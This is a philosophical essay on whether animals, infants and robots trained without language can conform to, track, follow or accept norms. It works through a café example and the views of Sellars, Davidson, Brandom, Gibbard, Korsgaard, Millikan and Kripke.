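# Whether learners without language can track norms

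## What it means to conform to a norm, track it, follow it or accept it

A norm is a standard by which conduct counts as correct or incorrect, permitted or forbidden. Norms govern promises and theft, but also how close to stand to a stranger and how loudly to talk, and most are not written into law. Adult humans learn norms, keep them, argue about them and criticize one another for breaking them, and they do much of this in words. Animals, infants and many trained machines have no language, yet some of them behave as if they respected standards of conduct, as when a dog stays off the sofa or a warehouse robot gives way to a person.

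Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what such behaviour amounts to. For most of the history of Western philosophy, philosophers assumed that only humans live under norms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity* (2026), that assumption has weakened in recent decades as research on the social lives of animals has grown, and the resulting debate is as much about concepts as about what particular species do. Several of those concepts sound alike in ordinary speech, and much of the apparent disagreement comes from confusing them.

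### Norms, regularities and physical limits

When it rains, nearly everyone in the street moves under awnings. An observer could predict this, but it need not involve a norm. Someone who stays in the open gets wet but has done nothing incorrect. *Human and nonhuman norms* (Andrews, Fitzpatrick and Westra, 2024) makes the same point with people who drink a lot of water on a hot day. Weather and bodily need explain these patterns. A social norm is also explained by how other people treat those who keep to the pattern and those who depart from it.

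A norm also differs from a physical limit, such as a locked gate, because it leaves the forbidden act possible. A norm can therefore survive frequent violation. If half the drivers on a road exceed the speed limit, the limit still applies to them. So a pattern of behaviour reflects a norm only if the agents could have acted otherwise and doing so would have been a mistake or an offence, not merely unusual.

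### One café, four newcomers

Suppose a café has a strip of dark tiles in front of the kitchen hatch. Staff carry boiling water across the tiles, and customers keep off them, though there is no sign. A newcomer stays for an hour and never steps on the tiles.

Suppose the newcomer is a dog, asleep at the far end of the room because the radiator there keeps it warm. The dog conforms to the norm because it behaves as the norm requires, whatever the cause. Since the cause doesn't matter, we can establish conformity just by watching the dog, but we learn very little by doing so. As Andrews and colleagues note, one can describe any observed behaviour as consistent with infinitely many rules. An hour asleep by the radiator fits "keep off the dark tiles" and "stay near the radiator" equally well.

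Suppose the newcomer is a delivery robot, trained in other cafés, that takes a detour around the strip. To track a norm is to conform to it reliably, in new cases too, because some mechanism in the agent responds to the features that determine what the norm requires. Here the relevant feature is where staff carry boiling water, and the colour of the floor only happens to coincide with it. The owner can test which of the two the robot responds to by moving the hatch to the opposite wall and leaving the tiles where they are. A robot that has learned to avoid dark tiles will keep avoiding a patch of floor that is now harmless and roll into the new danger zone, while one that tracks the norm will change its route. There is no agreed number of such variations that a robot must pass before we can safely say it tracks the norm. A robot that passes ten may fail the eleventh, in which case it was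 tracking something narrower than the norm.

The third newcomer is a toddler too young to talk. She chases a ball onto the tiles, stops, backs away and lets the ball go. Later she fusses when another child runs across them. She seems to be following a norm. An agent follows a norm when the norm itself guides it, so that it treats acts as fitting or unfitting and corrects itself. The telling evidence is that the agent corrects itself before anyone else reacts and responds in some way when others breach the norm.

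The toddler may instead be responding to the adults watching her. In *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, the philosopher Daniel Kelly describes a driver who loves speed but stays under 55 miles per hour to avoid a ticket, and accelerates where she knows there are no police. Kelly calls this an incentivized norm, in contrast to an internalized norm, which a person follows even with nothing to gain or fear. Removing the audience helps to distinguish the two. Andrews and colleagues cite cleaner fish, which feed on the parasites of larger fish and cheat more when their feeding partner cannot see them. If the toddler still backs off the tiles in an empty room, fear of disapproval becomes a less likely explanation.

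Conforming without an audience does not prove that she follows the norm. Plain habit can also persist when no one is watching, and Andrews and colleagues count simple reinforcement among the mechanisms that could sustain conformity then. Nor would a lapse prove that she fails to follow the norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) describes a diner who feels the pull of the norm to leave a 20% tip but leaves no tip anyway. Of the four relations, following is the hardest to demonstrate in an agent that cannot answer questions, and philosophers disagree about it most.

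The last newcomer is an adult who talks. Asked about the tiles, he explains that people could get scalded there. He holds to this when a friend wants to take a short cut, and he suggests that the rule should lapse once the kitchen has closed. He accepts the norm, in that he can endorse, defend and revise it. In *Concepts of Concepts as Normative*, the philosopher Allan Gibbard recalls using "accepting a system of norms" as a first approximation to the state of mind that people express when they make normative statements. Someone can know a norm without accepting it. Kelly mentions the scholar who has mastered the norms of ancient Sparta and feels no inclination to live by them. Being able to recite a rule is therefore not enough to show acceptance. The adult's view of the rule must also change when the reasons for it change.

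Accepting a norm does not guarantee conforming to it, tracking it or following it. The adult may sincerely defend the rule and then walk across the tiles while looking at his phone. The dog and the adult could also stand in different relations to the norm. A dog that has lived in the café for years may track the norm and perhaps follow it, and an adult may merely conform because his table happens to be by the window.

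### Learners without language, and how a machine learns

A non-linguistic learner is an animal, an infant or an artificial system that learns but neither uses human language nor has been trained on it. A dog that comes when called still qualifies, because it responds to a few sounds as signals but does not form sentences. Infants stop qualifying sooner than one might expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on normative cognition reports that children's understanding of normative language at eighteen months predicts how they enforce norms a year later, so words may shape a child's conduct well before she says much.

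Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, do not count as non-linguistic learners. They learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which is full of rules, excuses, praise and blame, so they are useful here only as a comparison. Many recent robots do not count either, because engineers build them on models that first learned from text. The café robot is a non-linguistic learner only if it was trained solely on camera images, movements and numerical scores.

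Such a robot typically runs on a neural network, a mathematical function with very many adjustable values called weights. Its inputs are numbers, such as the brightness of each point in a camera image. The network multiplies them by weights, adds the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums. It repeats this over many layers, and the final numbers set the speed of the wheels. At first the weights are random, so the output is useless. In the simplest kind of training, a program compares each output with the right answer, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes those changes. After many repetitions the network gives good answers, often for images that were not used in training. Nobody has written a rule into it, and whatever it has learned is spread across the weights.

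Often results can be judged better or worse, but there is no right answer to compare them with. Reinforcement learning deals with this by trial and error. The robot acts, its surroundings change, and a reward function gives the outcome a numerical score, called the reward. Training then adjusts the weights so that actions that led to high total rewards become more likely. The total is usually a discounted sum, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

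Suppose the robot earns 1 point for every cup it delivers and loses 0.2 for every step on the tiles. Crossing the strip takes three steps, which loses 0.6 points, but saves enough time to deliver one more cup. Ignoring the discount, the robot gains 0.4 by crossing, so training will push it towards crossing. If we raise the penalty to 0.5 a step, crossing loses 0.5 overall, and a well-trained robot stays off the tiles, as the norm requires. But under both penalties, the scoring represents stepping on the tiles only as a loss of points, not as forbidden. Whether such training can produce more than sensitivity to a penalty is disputed.

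### The learner, the teachers and the specification

A system without language can have trainers with language, which makes it easy to confuse three questions that need separate answers.

Whether a learner needs language to track norms depends on the form in which an agent can carry a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that if people stored norms only as sentences of a natural language such as English, it would seem to follow that language evolved before the capacity for norms and that infants and animals lack that capacity. Andrews and colleagues set out a scale of possible forms. A rule-like pattern may emerge from shared biology with hardly any mental representation. It may rest on simple learning that stores information about the pattern implicitly. Their example is model-free reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns which actions bring reward without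 building a model of its surroundings. The pattern may also rest on mental maps or motor plans, with feelings registering what is correct, or on thoughts that have the structure of sentences without being in any public language. Agents state rules aloud to one another only at the top of the scale, which Andrews and colleagues consider likely to be unique to humans.

Whether teachers need language is a separate question. Monsó and Moore (2023), in *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals*, summarise an account by the psychologist Cecilia Heyes that divides human normative life into compliance (acting so as to win approval and avoid disapproval), enforcement (reacting well or badly to what others do) and commentary (judging conduct in normative language). Only commentary consists of words. Some animals clearly influence learners without any. Andrews and colleagues report that female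 cowbirds affect how quickly males learn the local song by responding with sexual solicitation when a male happens to sing part of it. A dog trainer also uses treats and tone of voice, but she may be able to reward consistently only because she has put the rule into words for herself. Her success therefore doesn't settle whether a trainer needs language, though it shows that the dog does not.

The remaining question is whether anyone must specify the values explicitly, by stating in advance what the system should value, whether in words, rules or a hand-written reward function. The penalty for stepping on the tiles is an explicit specification. Suppose the engineers delete it and instead make the robot lose points whenever a customer shouts or flinches. No written rule now mentions tiles, and the robot has to work out from people's reactions where it may go. But an engineer still wrote the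 rule that shouting counts against it. The explicit specification is smaller and now covers reactions instead of tiles, and it is not obvious how much smaller it could get before the robot had nothing to learn from.

### Moral norms, conventions and standards of performance

The norm about the tiles protects people from burns. The same café may have a table that customers leave free for the regulars, purely by custom. There is also a right way to foam milk, which a trainee barista can get wrong without harming anyone or breaking any custom. A learner might be sensitive to one of these standards but not to the others.

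The best-known attempt to separate moral norms from conventions comes from the developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel, whose work since the 1970s is the subject of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*. Turiel and his collaborators told children about small misdeeds and asked whether the act was wrong, whether it would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it, whether it would be wrong at another school or time, and why. Children typically said that hitting another child was wrong whatever the authorities decided and wherever it happened, and they explained this by the harm done. They said that wearing pyjamas to school was wrong only where a rule forbade it. Most children responded differently to the two kinds of act by their fourth birthday.

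How much this reveals about morality in general remains contested. Richard Shweder and Jonathan Haidt objected that people in non-Western cultures treat a much wider range of acts as moral offences than Turiel's definition allows, since it is based on harm, justice and rights. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* instead places norms on gradients of how generally they apply, how far people keep them for their own sake, and what corrective attitudes a breach provokes. On that approach, moral and conventional norms may form clusters without a sharp border. A more basic difficulty for learners without language is that Turiel's test consists of questions. A researcher can say that the norm about the tiles concerns harm but cannot ask the dog whether stepping on them would be wrong even if the owner allowed it.

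Standards of correct performance may be easier to find in learners without language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on animals describes proposals by Jonathan Birch and Kim Sterelny that human norms grew out of skilled toolmaking, in which the maker has an internal model of how the product should turn out. Birch and Sterelny confine this to the human lineage, but others see something similar in chimpanzees choosing probes to fish for termites. Even if the chimpanzees have such a standard, sensing that a stick is wrong for the job is quite different from sensing that taking another's stick is forbidden. The same caution applies to a robot that adjusts its grip on a slipping cup.

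### The main positions

Wilfrid Sellars and, after him, Robert Brandom tie following norms to taking part in a language. Christine Korsgaard, who takes a Kantian view, requires self-government, the capacity to step back from one's motives and consider whether one ought to act on them. Michael Tomasello holds that obligation arises from acting together as a "we", which he considers distinctively human.

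Other philosophers require less of a learner. Ruth Millikan derives standards of correctness from biological function, meaning what a trait or mechanism was selected to do. Hannah Ginsborg argues that a learner can have a primitive sense that its response fits the situation without first grasping a rule. Mark Rowlands holds that an animal moved to help by a companion's distress can act for a moral reason, even if it cannot reflect on that reason and deserves no blame when it fails. Paul Churchland describes moral knowledge as trained abilities to recognise and respond to situations, which a neural network can have without storing rules. Kristin Andrews and Evan Westra start with the community instead, and treat social norms as patterns that members' reactions maintain, whatever goes on in each individual mind.

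There is a similar disagreement about artificial agents. Some researchers expect these agents to pick up norms from the sanctions they encounter, much as a newcomer to the café might. The philosopher Travis LaCroix argues that no artificial system can be robustly aligned with human values without linguistic communication.

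## The view that following a norm requires language

Following a rule seems to require some grasp of what it demands, and the most obvious sign of that grasp is being able to put the demand into words. Several philosophers have built on this thought to argue that creatures without language cannot follow norms, or can do so only in a reduced sense. They grant that a dog can keep off the tiles in the café, and can grant that it might do as well in a café it has never visited. They doubt that the norm itself guides the dog, but they disagree about what is missing.

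### The regress of rules

Wilfrid Sellars's essay "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954) opens with a problem for the seemingly harmless thesis that people master a language by coming to obey the rules that govern its words. One such rule might be to call something red only if it is red. For Sellars, a person who obeys a rule doesn't just happen to act in line with it, but understands it and acts as she does because the rule requires it. But the rule is a sentence, so she must already know a language in which to understand it. That language has its own rules, which she could have learned to obey only by understanding a further language, and so on without end. If the thesis were true as it stands, nobody could learn a first language. It therefore needs to be revised, since toddlers do learn one.

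Taken alone, the regress counts against the view that norms need language, because it implies that some correct behaviour must come before any understanding of the rules that make it correct. In *Meaning as Functional Classification*, Sellars (1974) calls this behaviour pattern-governed, meaning that it shows a pattern because something has selectively reinforced the tendency to produce it, and not because the creature intends the pattern. Natural selection shaped the dances that honeybees use to direct one another to food in this way, and trainers can shape behaviour in this way on purpose. A parent who smiles when a toddler says "red" at a tomato, and frowns when the toddler says it at a lime, is selecting a pattern that the toddler does not yet understand.

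Sellars (1969), in *Language as thought and as communication*, distinguishes two kinds of rule that fit these two roles. Rules of action concern what someone ought to do, such as keep a promise. Rules of criticism concern how something ought to be. Akagi (2009), in *Sellars on Functionalism and Normativity*, repeats two examples: clocks ought to strike on the quarter hour, and one ought to feel sympathy for the bereaved. A clock can conform without any idea of quarter hours, but if it ought to strike, someone ought to make sure that it does. Giromini (2023), in *Deberes de ser*, describes this as a division of labour between whatever has to fit the rule and whoever is responsible for making it fit. If the toddler calls the lime red, any blame belongs to her trainer.

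A guide dog is in much the same position as the toddler. It ought to stop at kerbs, and its trainer ought to make sure that it does, but only the trainer has to understand the rule. A dog that stops at kerbs conforms to the rule, and if it also stops at kerbs in streets it has never walked before, it tracks the rule. So on Sellars's account, an animal can both conform to a rule and track it. Following and accepting a rule come later, when the learner can classify and criticise utterances, including her own. She can then become, as Sellars puts it, someone who trains herself.

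The dog's behaviour can be correct or incorrect even if only the trainer has the rule in mind. Giromini argues similarly that if a clock stays silent at quarter past, something is wrong with the clock, whatever reasons the clockmaker had for wanting it to strike. According to Akagi, this sort of correctness does not apply to falling chalk or dissolving salt, because nothing has selected those events for their pattern. A creature without language can therefore get things wrong in this sense, but that does not show that it follows a norm, because a clock can also get things wrong and does not follow norms.

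Akagi recounts that Sellars also imagined machines that do more than a clock, "anthropoid robots of the future" that sense their surroundings by radio and radar and print marks on a tape that help steer them. The marks correspond to things outside, such as lightning, roughly as a map corresponds to a coastline. Sellars calls this relation picturing and treats it as a fact about the machine that involves no norms. Such a robot could record where boiling water is and steer around it, which is all that tracking requires. Whether its marks also mean anything, as words do, depends on their role in a larger system of observing, inferring and acting.

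I think the weak point is the step from training to self-criticism. Sellars was explaining how children master a language, so the self-criticism he describes is criticism of utterances. This does not show that criticizing other conduct requires words. The toddler who backs off the tiles corrects her own movement, and Sellars gives no argument that she must first be able to describe it. He also warns against assuming that a child completes one level of language before starting the next. He writes that she gropes at all of them together, which makes it hard to say when her trainers' grasp of a rule becomes hers.

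### Error and the concept of belief

Donald Davidson gave a reason to think that genuine self-correction requires language. His argument was about belief, but it bears on norms if treating an act as wrong includes believing that it was wrong.

"Thought and Talk" (1975) argues that a creature can have beliefs only if it interprets the speech of others. According to the paper, a creature with beliefs must understand that it might be mistaken, which requires the concept of belief, the idea of a state that may or may not match how things are. The contrast between what someone holds true and what is true arises only when creatures interpret one another's speech, because an interpreter constantly has to decide whether a speaker means something unexpected or is mistaken.

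In "Rational Animals" (1982), Davidson discusses an example from the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat that seems to run up an oak but swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple. The dog barks at the oak, and we naturally say it thinks the cat is there. If the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, does the dog think the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? Davidson argues that we could answer such questions only by crediting the dog with many general beliefs about trees, and he doubts that anything a dog does could justify this. He also considers a man who believes he has a coin in his pocket and then finds the pocket empty. The man is surprised partly because he notices that his earlier belief was false, whereas a dog can be startled without thinking that it had been wrong.

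Davidson connects this with speech through a comparison with surveying. A person fixed in one place can see an object's direction but cannot work out its distance without a second vantage point. Similarly, he suggests, two creatures who react to the same thing and communicate about it can arrive at the idea of an object that is independent of them both. He admits that he cannot show this is the only way to arrive at that idea. This is a large gap in his argument, because his conclusion about animals depends on there being no other way.

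If the argument works, a creature without language can still conform to norms and track them, since it can discriminate oaks from maples, or safe floor from dangerous floor, without beliefs about either. But it could not follow a norm if following involves the thought that one has made a mistake. It also could not accept a norm, since nobody can defend a norm without thinking that some things count in its favour.

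Critics reply that Davidson over-intellectualises belief by requiring believers to have the understanding we use when we reflect on our beliefs. A dog that gives up on the oak and tries the maple has changed course because its first attempt failed. It seems possible to revise a mistaken belief in this way without having the concept of a mistaken belief. Davidson's requirement may also exclude young children. In a test that the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983, a child has to predict where a character will look for something that was moved while he was away. Children generally pass spoken versions of this test at around four. On a strict reading of the requirement, a three-year-old who says that her mother is in the garden may not believe it. Davidson can accept a partial grasp of error as enough, but then he has to explain why a partial grasp should depend on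 speech.

Those who argue that a dog can follow a norm also need evidence that the dog itself registers its act as wrong. Evidence that it behaves differently next time is not enough. Training improves a neural network's later outputs too, but the training program does the correcting, so nothing in the network has to register an earlier output as an error.

### Responding and committing oneself

Robert Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) emphasizes what people owe one another when they speak. Brandom observes that even simple things can respond reliably to their surroundings. Iron rusts in damp air, so in a thin sense it sorts its surroundings into damp and dry. A thermostat sorts temperatures, and a parrot can learn to squawk "That's red" at red things as dependably as any person. If reliable sorting were enough to have a concept, iron would have the concept of dampness. So a person who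 says "That's red" must be doing something that the parrot is not.

Brandom thinks a competent speaker differs from a parrot because she can make inferences. *Inferentialism, Naturalism, and the Ought-To-Bes of Perceptual Cognition* (O'Shea, 2018) quotes a passage in which he says that the parrot does not treat "That's red" as incompatible with "That's green", or as following from "That's scarlet". A competent speaker does both. When she makes a claim, she commits herself to what follows from it, and other people may rely on it, ask for her reasons, or object if she later says something incompatible with it. Brandom compares this to a game in which every player keeps score of what the others have committed themselves to and are entitled to say. Because he thinks that only assertions can both serve as reasons and need reasons, he concludes that a creature that cannot assert anything cannot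 take on such commitments.

In the café, a customer who agrees that people must keep clear of boiling water is committed to more than avoiding the tiles. If staff begin carrying kettles through the side door, a friend can point out that the side door is now off limits too, and the customer has to agree, explain why not, or give up the principle. A robot might also start avoiding the side door, and it would then be tracking the norm, but on Brandom's view it would not have conceded anything to anyone.

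A creature without language therefore cannot accept a norm. Brandom's position on following is less sweeping than it first appears. In the same book, he imagines a community without language whose members use sticks to beat anyone who breaks a norm of conduct, and he counts the beatings as a practical way of treating the act as incorrect. If every norm were an explicit rule, people would need a further rule to tell them how to apply it. To avoid this version of Sellars's regress, Brandom needs norms in practice before there are norms in words. He also thinks that regular behaviour alone is not enough, because any stretch of behaviour fits many rules, which is the observation behind Saul Kripke's puzzle about rule-following. For Brandom, language makes possible the kind of following in which an agent acts on a reason that others can ask it to defend.

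It also matters who has to defend a claim. O'Shea notes that Sellars requires anyone who reports seeing something red to know that she is a reliable judge in such conditions, whereas Brandom allows someone else to vouch for her. Adults regularly vouch for toddlers. If that can help give a toddler's words their standing, it is less obvious why a trainer could not do something similar for a dog. Brandom can reply that being credited with a commitment is different from acknowledging it. But then we need to know whether a commitment can be acknowledged without speech.

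Nelson (2024), in *The Nonlinguistic Mind*, argues that learners without language can follow norms. Nelson accepts for the sake of argument that concepts come in groups and that using them means taking part in social practices with standards, but denies that concepts therefore require language. Nelson argues that if children could acquire concepts only through language, they could never acquire any, and that the only way to avoid this result also removes the reason for reserving concepts for speakers. This looks like the regress of rules applied to acquiring concepts. A defender of Brandom might answer, as Sellars would, that adults train the child until she can take part. But the child must already have some abilities to be trained, and the defender has to say which of them every nonhuman animal lacks.

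Nelson also discusses parrots that do better than Brandom's. In a relational matching task, an animal that sees two identical items, for example, has to choose another pair that are identical to each other but quite different from the first. Crows and amazon parrots have solved such tasks, and Nelson takes this to show that they grasp the concepts of same and different. Solving these tasks falls far short of giving reasons, but it is more than a trained response to a colour.

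The more direct challenge concerns chimpanzees, which give a call known as a pant grunt to those who rank above them. On Nelson's account, a chimpanzee that pant-grunts, or conspicuously fails to, takes a position on its place in the hierarchy, and others can draw conclusions from this and hold it responsible. Drawing conclusions isn't enough to make the grunt a commitment, since people also infer rain from dark clouds without holding the clouds responsible if it stays dry. Whether it is a commitment depends on how other chimpanzees react when one grunts submissively and then behaves like a superior. If they only revise their expectations, the grunt is just a useful sign. If they react to the mismatch itself as an offence, Brandom's contrast between responding and committing oneself starts to look less like a contrast between animals and speakers.

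### The grip of a norm

Allan Gibbard gives language a smaller role. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), he distinguishes accepting a norm from being in its grip. He illustrates the difference with Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments from the early 1960s, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give a man in another room what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. In the best-known versions, about two thirds continued to the highest setting, many of them sweating, trembling and protesting. Gibbard suggests that such people accepted that they ought to stop but were in the grip of norms of cooperation and obedience.

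Gibbard's case for linking acceptance of a norm to language starts from what people do when they talk things over. They discuss situations that are not in front of them, such as what someone should have done yesterday or how to divide tomorrow's catch. They take positions, press each other to be consistent, and tend to be moved by what they have said. Gibbard thinks this tendency helped our ancestors coordinate in advance. On his view, to accept a norm is, roughly, to be disposed to avow it in free discussion, real or imagined, and to be moved by it as a result. Such discussion requires language, so acceptance does too.

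Being in the grip of a norm does not require discussion. The volunteers acted against what they would have said if asked calmly beforehand. Gibbard's argument therefore implies only that learners without language cannot accept norms. It leaves open whether an animal or an infant can follow a norm in the sense of treating acts as fitting or unfitting.

An observation in Lamm's *Forever united* (2014) illustrates how a child might grasp a norm before she can reason about it explicitly. Lamm holds that explicit reasoning about what is permitted is linguistic, even in preschool children. But Lamm also describes a girl, "Dora", who before she was one used "hi" and "bye" interchangeably when arriving at and leaving day care, and became upset if nobody returned the greeting. She wanted the ritual completed but could not have discussed why. The example is only suggestive, because it involves one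 child and her ritual was made of words.

Lamm adds that language and the capacity for norms may have evolved together, each shaping the other, and that children may now be born ready to follow norms that arose only because our ancestors talked. Infants could then follow norms before learning to speak, even though our species could not have reached that point without language. If so, we could infer little about dogs from babies.

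### Stepping back from a motive

Christine Korsgaard's requirement for following a norm is reflection on one's motives rather than language. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) and later essays, she starts from the idea that an animal's desires and perceptions move it to act without its asking whether they should. A dog that wants the sandwich on the table and fears a scolding acts on whichever motive is stronger. A person in the same position can notice that she wants the sandwich and consider whether wanting it is a good enough reason to take it. Korsgaard argues that someone acts on a norm only if she can evaluate her motives in this way and act on her verdict. She calls this capacity normative self-government and thinks that other animals lack it.

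On this view a dog can conform to norms and track them, but it cannot follow or accept one. The argument so far concerns reflection, and it needs a further premise to show that reflection requires language. José Luis Bermúdez supplies one. According to Nelson, Bermúdez argues that to grasp a logical concept such as "not" we have to think about how the parts of a thought contribute to its truth, and that we can think about thoughts only through language. The underlying idea is that we can examine a thought only if something keeps it fixed in mind, as a sentence does. If Bermúdez is right, nobody can ask whether "I am hungry" is a good reason to take the sandwich without a sentence to examine.

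Some kinds of self-monitoring do not seem to require language. In experiments that the psychologist Robert Hampton published in 2001, rhesus monkeys could decline a memory test in return for a smaller but certain reward. They scored better on the tests they chose to take than on those they could not decline, which suggests that they could tell whether they remembered. But knowing that one's memory is poor is very different from judging that one's hunger is no excuse for breaking a norm. The experiments make it hard to maintain that a creature without language cannot have any access to its own states, but they do not show that it can evaluate those states as reasons.

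The over-intellectualising objection also applies to adults here. Someone who pulls a stranger's child out of the road does not examine her impulse first, and most everyday courtesy is just as unreflective. Korsgaard can answer that such a person could reflect, and that the capacity is what matters. This answer covers most adults, but it does not cover infants, or adults whose cognitive disabilities leave them unable to assess their motives but who are visibly distressed when they have hurt someone. The theory implies that no norm guides anything they do, which seems to me a serious weakness. Mark Rowlands attacks the reflection requirement itself.

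A second objection is that the requirement may confuse what justifies morality with what moral psychology requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on animals distinguishes a descriptive sense of "morality", the values an individual or group lives by, from a normative sense, the values that are correct or best justified. It cautions that researchers who borrow from Kant or Hume to describe animal minds can bring in commitments about which values are justified. Kantian reflection may well be how a person establishes that a norm has authority over her, but it would not follow that a norm can guide only those who can establish this. The entry adds that some philosophers think an animal could have psychological capacities that engage with morality even if it would be wrong to blame it for anything.

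Korsgaard could reply that the difference she has in mind is psychological. A driver who keeps to the speed limit only to avoid a ticket has a motive that happens to agree with the norm but is not guided by it. This distinction seems right, though she still needs a way to tell the two cases apart in a creature that cannot explain why it acts.

### Commitment as a testable capacity

Fleig-Goldstein (2026) tries to provide such a test in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, arguing that it is reasonable to hold an AI system accountable only if it is committed to the relevant norms. Following the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, Fleig-Goldstein says that a committed agent is ready to criticise itself, or accept criticism, when it falls short, and to try to do better. Being committed to something differs from being disposed to do it. People can be committed to doing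 more about climate change while admitting that they do too little, and someone may be likely to become a compulsive user of social media without thinking that she ought to. So a violation can come from an agent that is committed to the norm and has failed, or from one that was never competent to keep it.

Fleig-Goldstein proposes testing systems for normative commitments by looking for a capacity called meta-reflection. A system has this capacity with respect to a goal if, when its own internal limits change, it changes how it solves the problem so that it keeps performing as well as its resources allow. An experimenter sets a task with a definite goal, observes the system's choices, and then alters something like the memory available to it. The limits at which the system stops adapting show how strong its commitment is. Fleig-Goldstein claims that meta-reflection is both necessary and sufficient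 for having a normative commitment. One alternative is to search inside a system for a belief that it ought not to do something, but Fleig-Goldstein considers this infeasible for the foreseeable future, and mentions attempts to read beliefs out of language models that failed after changes as basic as adding a negation.

The definition doesn't mention words, and Fleig-Goldstein defends it with cases from animals, people and machines. A café robot trained only on images, movements and scores could in principle meet it. Suppose an owner tests two such robots by dimming their cameras and cutting the computing power available for planning. One carries on at full speed along a route it can no longer check, and rolls into a waiter carrying a kettle. The other slows down, keeps farther from the hatch and waits whenever it can't tell whether the way is clear. Unlike moving the hatch to the opposite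 wall, this test changes the robot rather than the world. The robot has to compensate for its own shortcomings, which is a kind of self-regulation that doesn't require inner speech.

Fluent speech does not guarantee norm-following either, since a system can evidently talk well about norms while being only shallowly committed to them. Fleig-Goldstein cites a criticism by the philosopher Raphaël Millière that the usual training of chatbots instils habits, such as refusing certain requests and repeating safety phrases, without the capacity to reason through conflicts between norms. Users can exploit this by making requests that set honesty against harmlessness.

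I am less sure that passing the test is sufficient. Imagine a dog that steals sausages. When it goes lame, it stops jumping for them and learns to wait under the table, and when its sight fails, it relies on smell. It adapts to its own limits about as well as any dog could, but we would hardly say that it is committed to a norm of stealing sausages, or that it thinks it ought to steal them. A resourceful addict raises the same problem. Meta-reflection may show how firmly a system holds to a goal without showing that it treats the goal as a norm. The readiness for self-criticism that Bilgrami describes would help to separate goals from norms, if we could observe it in a creature that cannot speak. We would have to find some difference between how the dog reacts when it fails to get the sausage and how it reacts when it has done something it considers out of place.

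## The view that biological function or a sense of fit is enough

A guide dog that walks straight over a kerb breaks its trainer's rule, but most animals have no trainer to set standards for them. In *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, Millikan (1990) argues that such standards come from the history that explains why an animal behaves as it does. Ginsborg (2011), in *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*, bases them instead on a learner's sense that a response fits what came before. Both were responding to a puzzle about arithmetic that Saul Kripke drew from Ludwig Wittgenstein and published in 1982.

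### Plus and quus

Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she says 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, which Kripke calls quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum she has ever done fits both plus and quus. If she meant quus, she should now say 5, so the sceptic asks what makes it true that she meant plus.

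She might answer that she learned to add by counting out both numbers together. But perhaps by "count" she meant "quount", which matches counting in every case so far and then diverges. Any instruction she gave herself needs interpreting, and so does any instruction for interpreting it, much as in Sellars's regress of rules. She might instead appeal to her disposition to say 125. Kripke's main objection is that a disposition concerns what she will say, when the question was what she should say. People are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who often forgets to carry may be disposed to say 115, but that does not make 115 right. And some numbers are too long for anyone to add, so nobody is disposed to give their sum.

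The puzzle would remain even if she remembered everything. Alexander Miller's chapter *Kripke's Wittgenstein's Skepticism about Rules and Meaning* (2024) stresses Kripke's remark that even an omniscient being with access to her whole mental history and behaviour would find nothing that settles the matter. Kripke reads Wittgenstein as accepting this and appealing instead to the agreement of a community.

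Nothing here depends on the learner being a person. Suppose engineers train a network to decide how much room the café robot should leave when it passes someone. They give it three examples: 20 centimetres for a person walking at 1 kilometre per hour, 40 at 2 and 60 at 3. If v is the speed, the examples fit the rule 20v. They fit this rule equally well:

20v − 10(v − 1)(v − 2)(v − 3)

The added term is zero at each of the three speeds. At 4 kilometres per hour, the first rule gives 80 centimetres and the second gives 80 − 60 = 20. A fourth example at that speed would eliminate this rival, but multiplying the added term by (v − 4) produces another that fits all four examples.

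An engineer can run the network to find out what it does at 4 kilometres per hour. But if it leaves 20 centimetres, inspecting its weights won't show whether it has broken the first rule or kept the second, because the weights are the same on either description. Networks often settle on fairly smooth functions, which is one reason they can learn from limited data, but this is also a fact about what they do, so it doesn't settle the question either.

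### The hoverfly's turn

On Millikan's account, someone who means to follow a rule has the purpose of following it, and goes wrong when she fails to do so. She cannot have represented all her purposes to herself, because each representation would need a further purpose to settle how she should interpret it. Some purposes must therefore be unexpressed, and Millikan argues that these are biological. A heart pumps blood and makes a sound, but only pumping is its purpose, because only pumping helps explain why animals with hearts survived and reproduced.

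Her main example is the male hoverfly, which hovers in one place and darts after passing females. It doesn't chase the female from behind. It turns and accelerates in a straight line to where she is going to be. This works because females are all about the same size, so males first detect them at about 0.7 metres. Females also cruise at a standard speed of about 8 metres per second, and males accelerate at a roughly constant rate. Given these regularities, the male can intercept her by obeying a simple formula:

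turn = angle of her image on his retina − (angular velocity of the image ÷ 10) ± 180°

If the image is 60° off centre and moving at 100° per second, the formula gives 60 − 10 − 180 = −130, a turn of 130° in the opposite direction. The biologists Thomas Collett and Michael Land found that males follow the formula even when the target is a dried pea or a flying block of wood. Millikan thinks it very unlikely that the fly represents the formula; it has a mechanism that produces the turn.

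Suppose that, by chance, no female has ever approached a male so that her image moved clockwise at between 500° and 510° per second. We can then define a "quoverfly rule", which is the same as the hoverfly rule except that it requires the male to stay put in that range. Both rules fit every successful encounter in the history of the species. Millikan argues that only the hoverfly rule explains those successes. The exception for that range played no part in bringing males and females together, so the explanation loses nothing without it. Similarly, a red fur-lined coat keeps its owner warm because of the fur, and its color adds nothing to the explanation.

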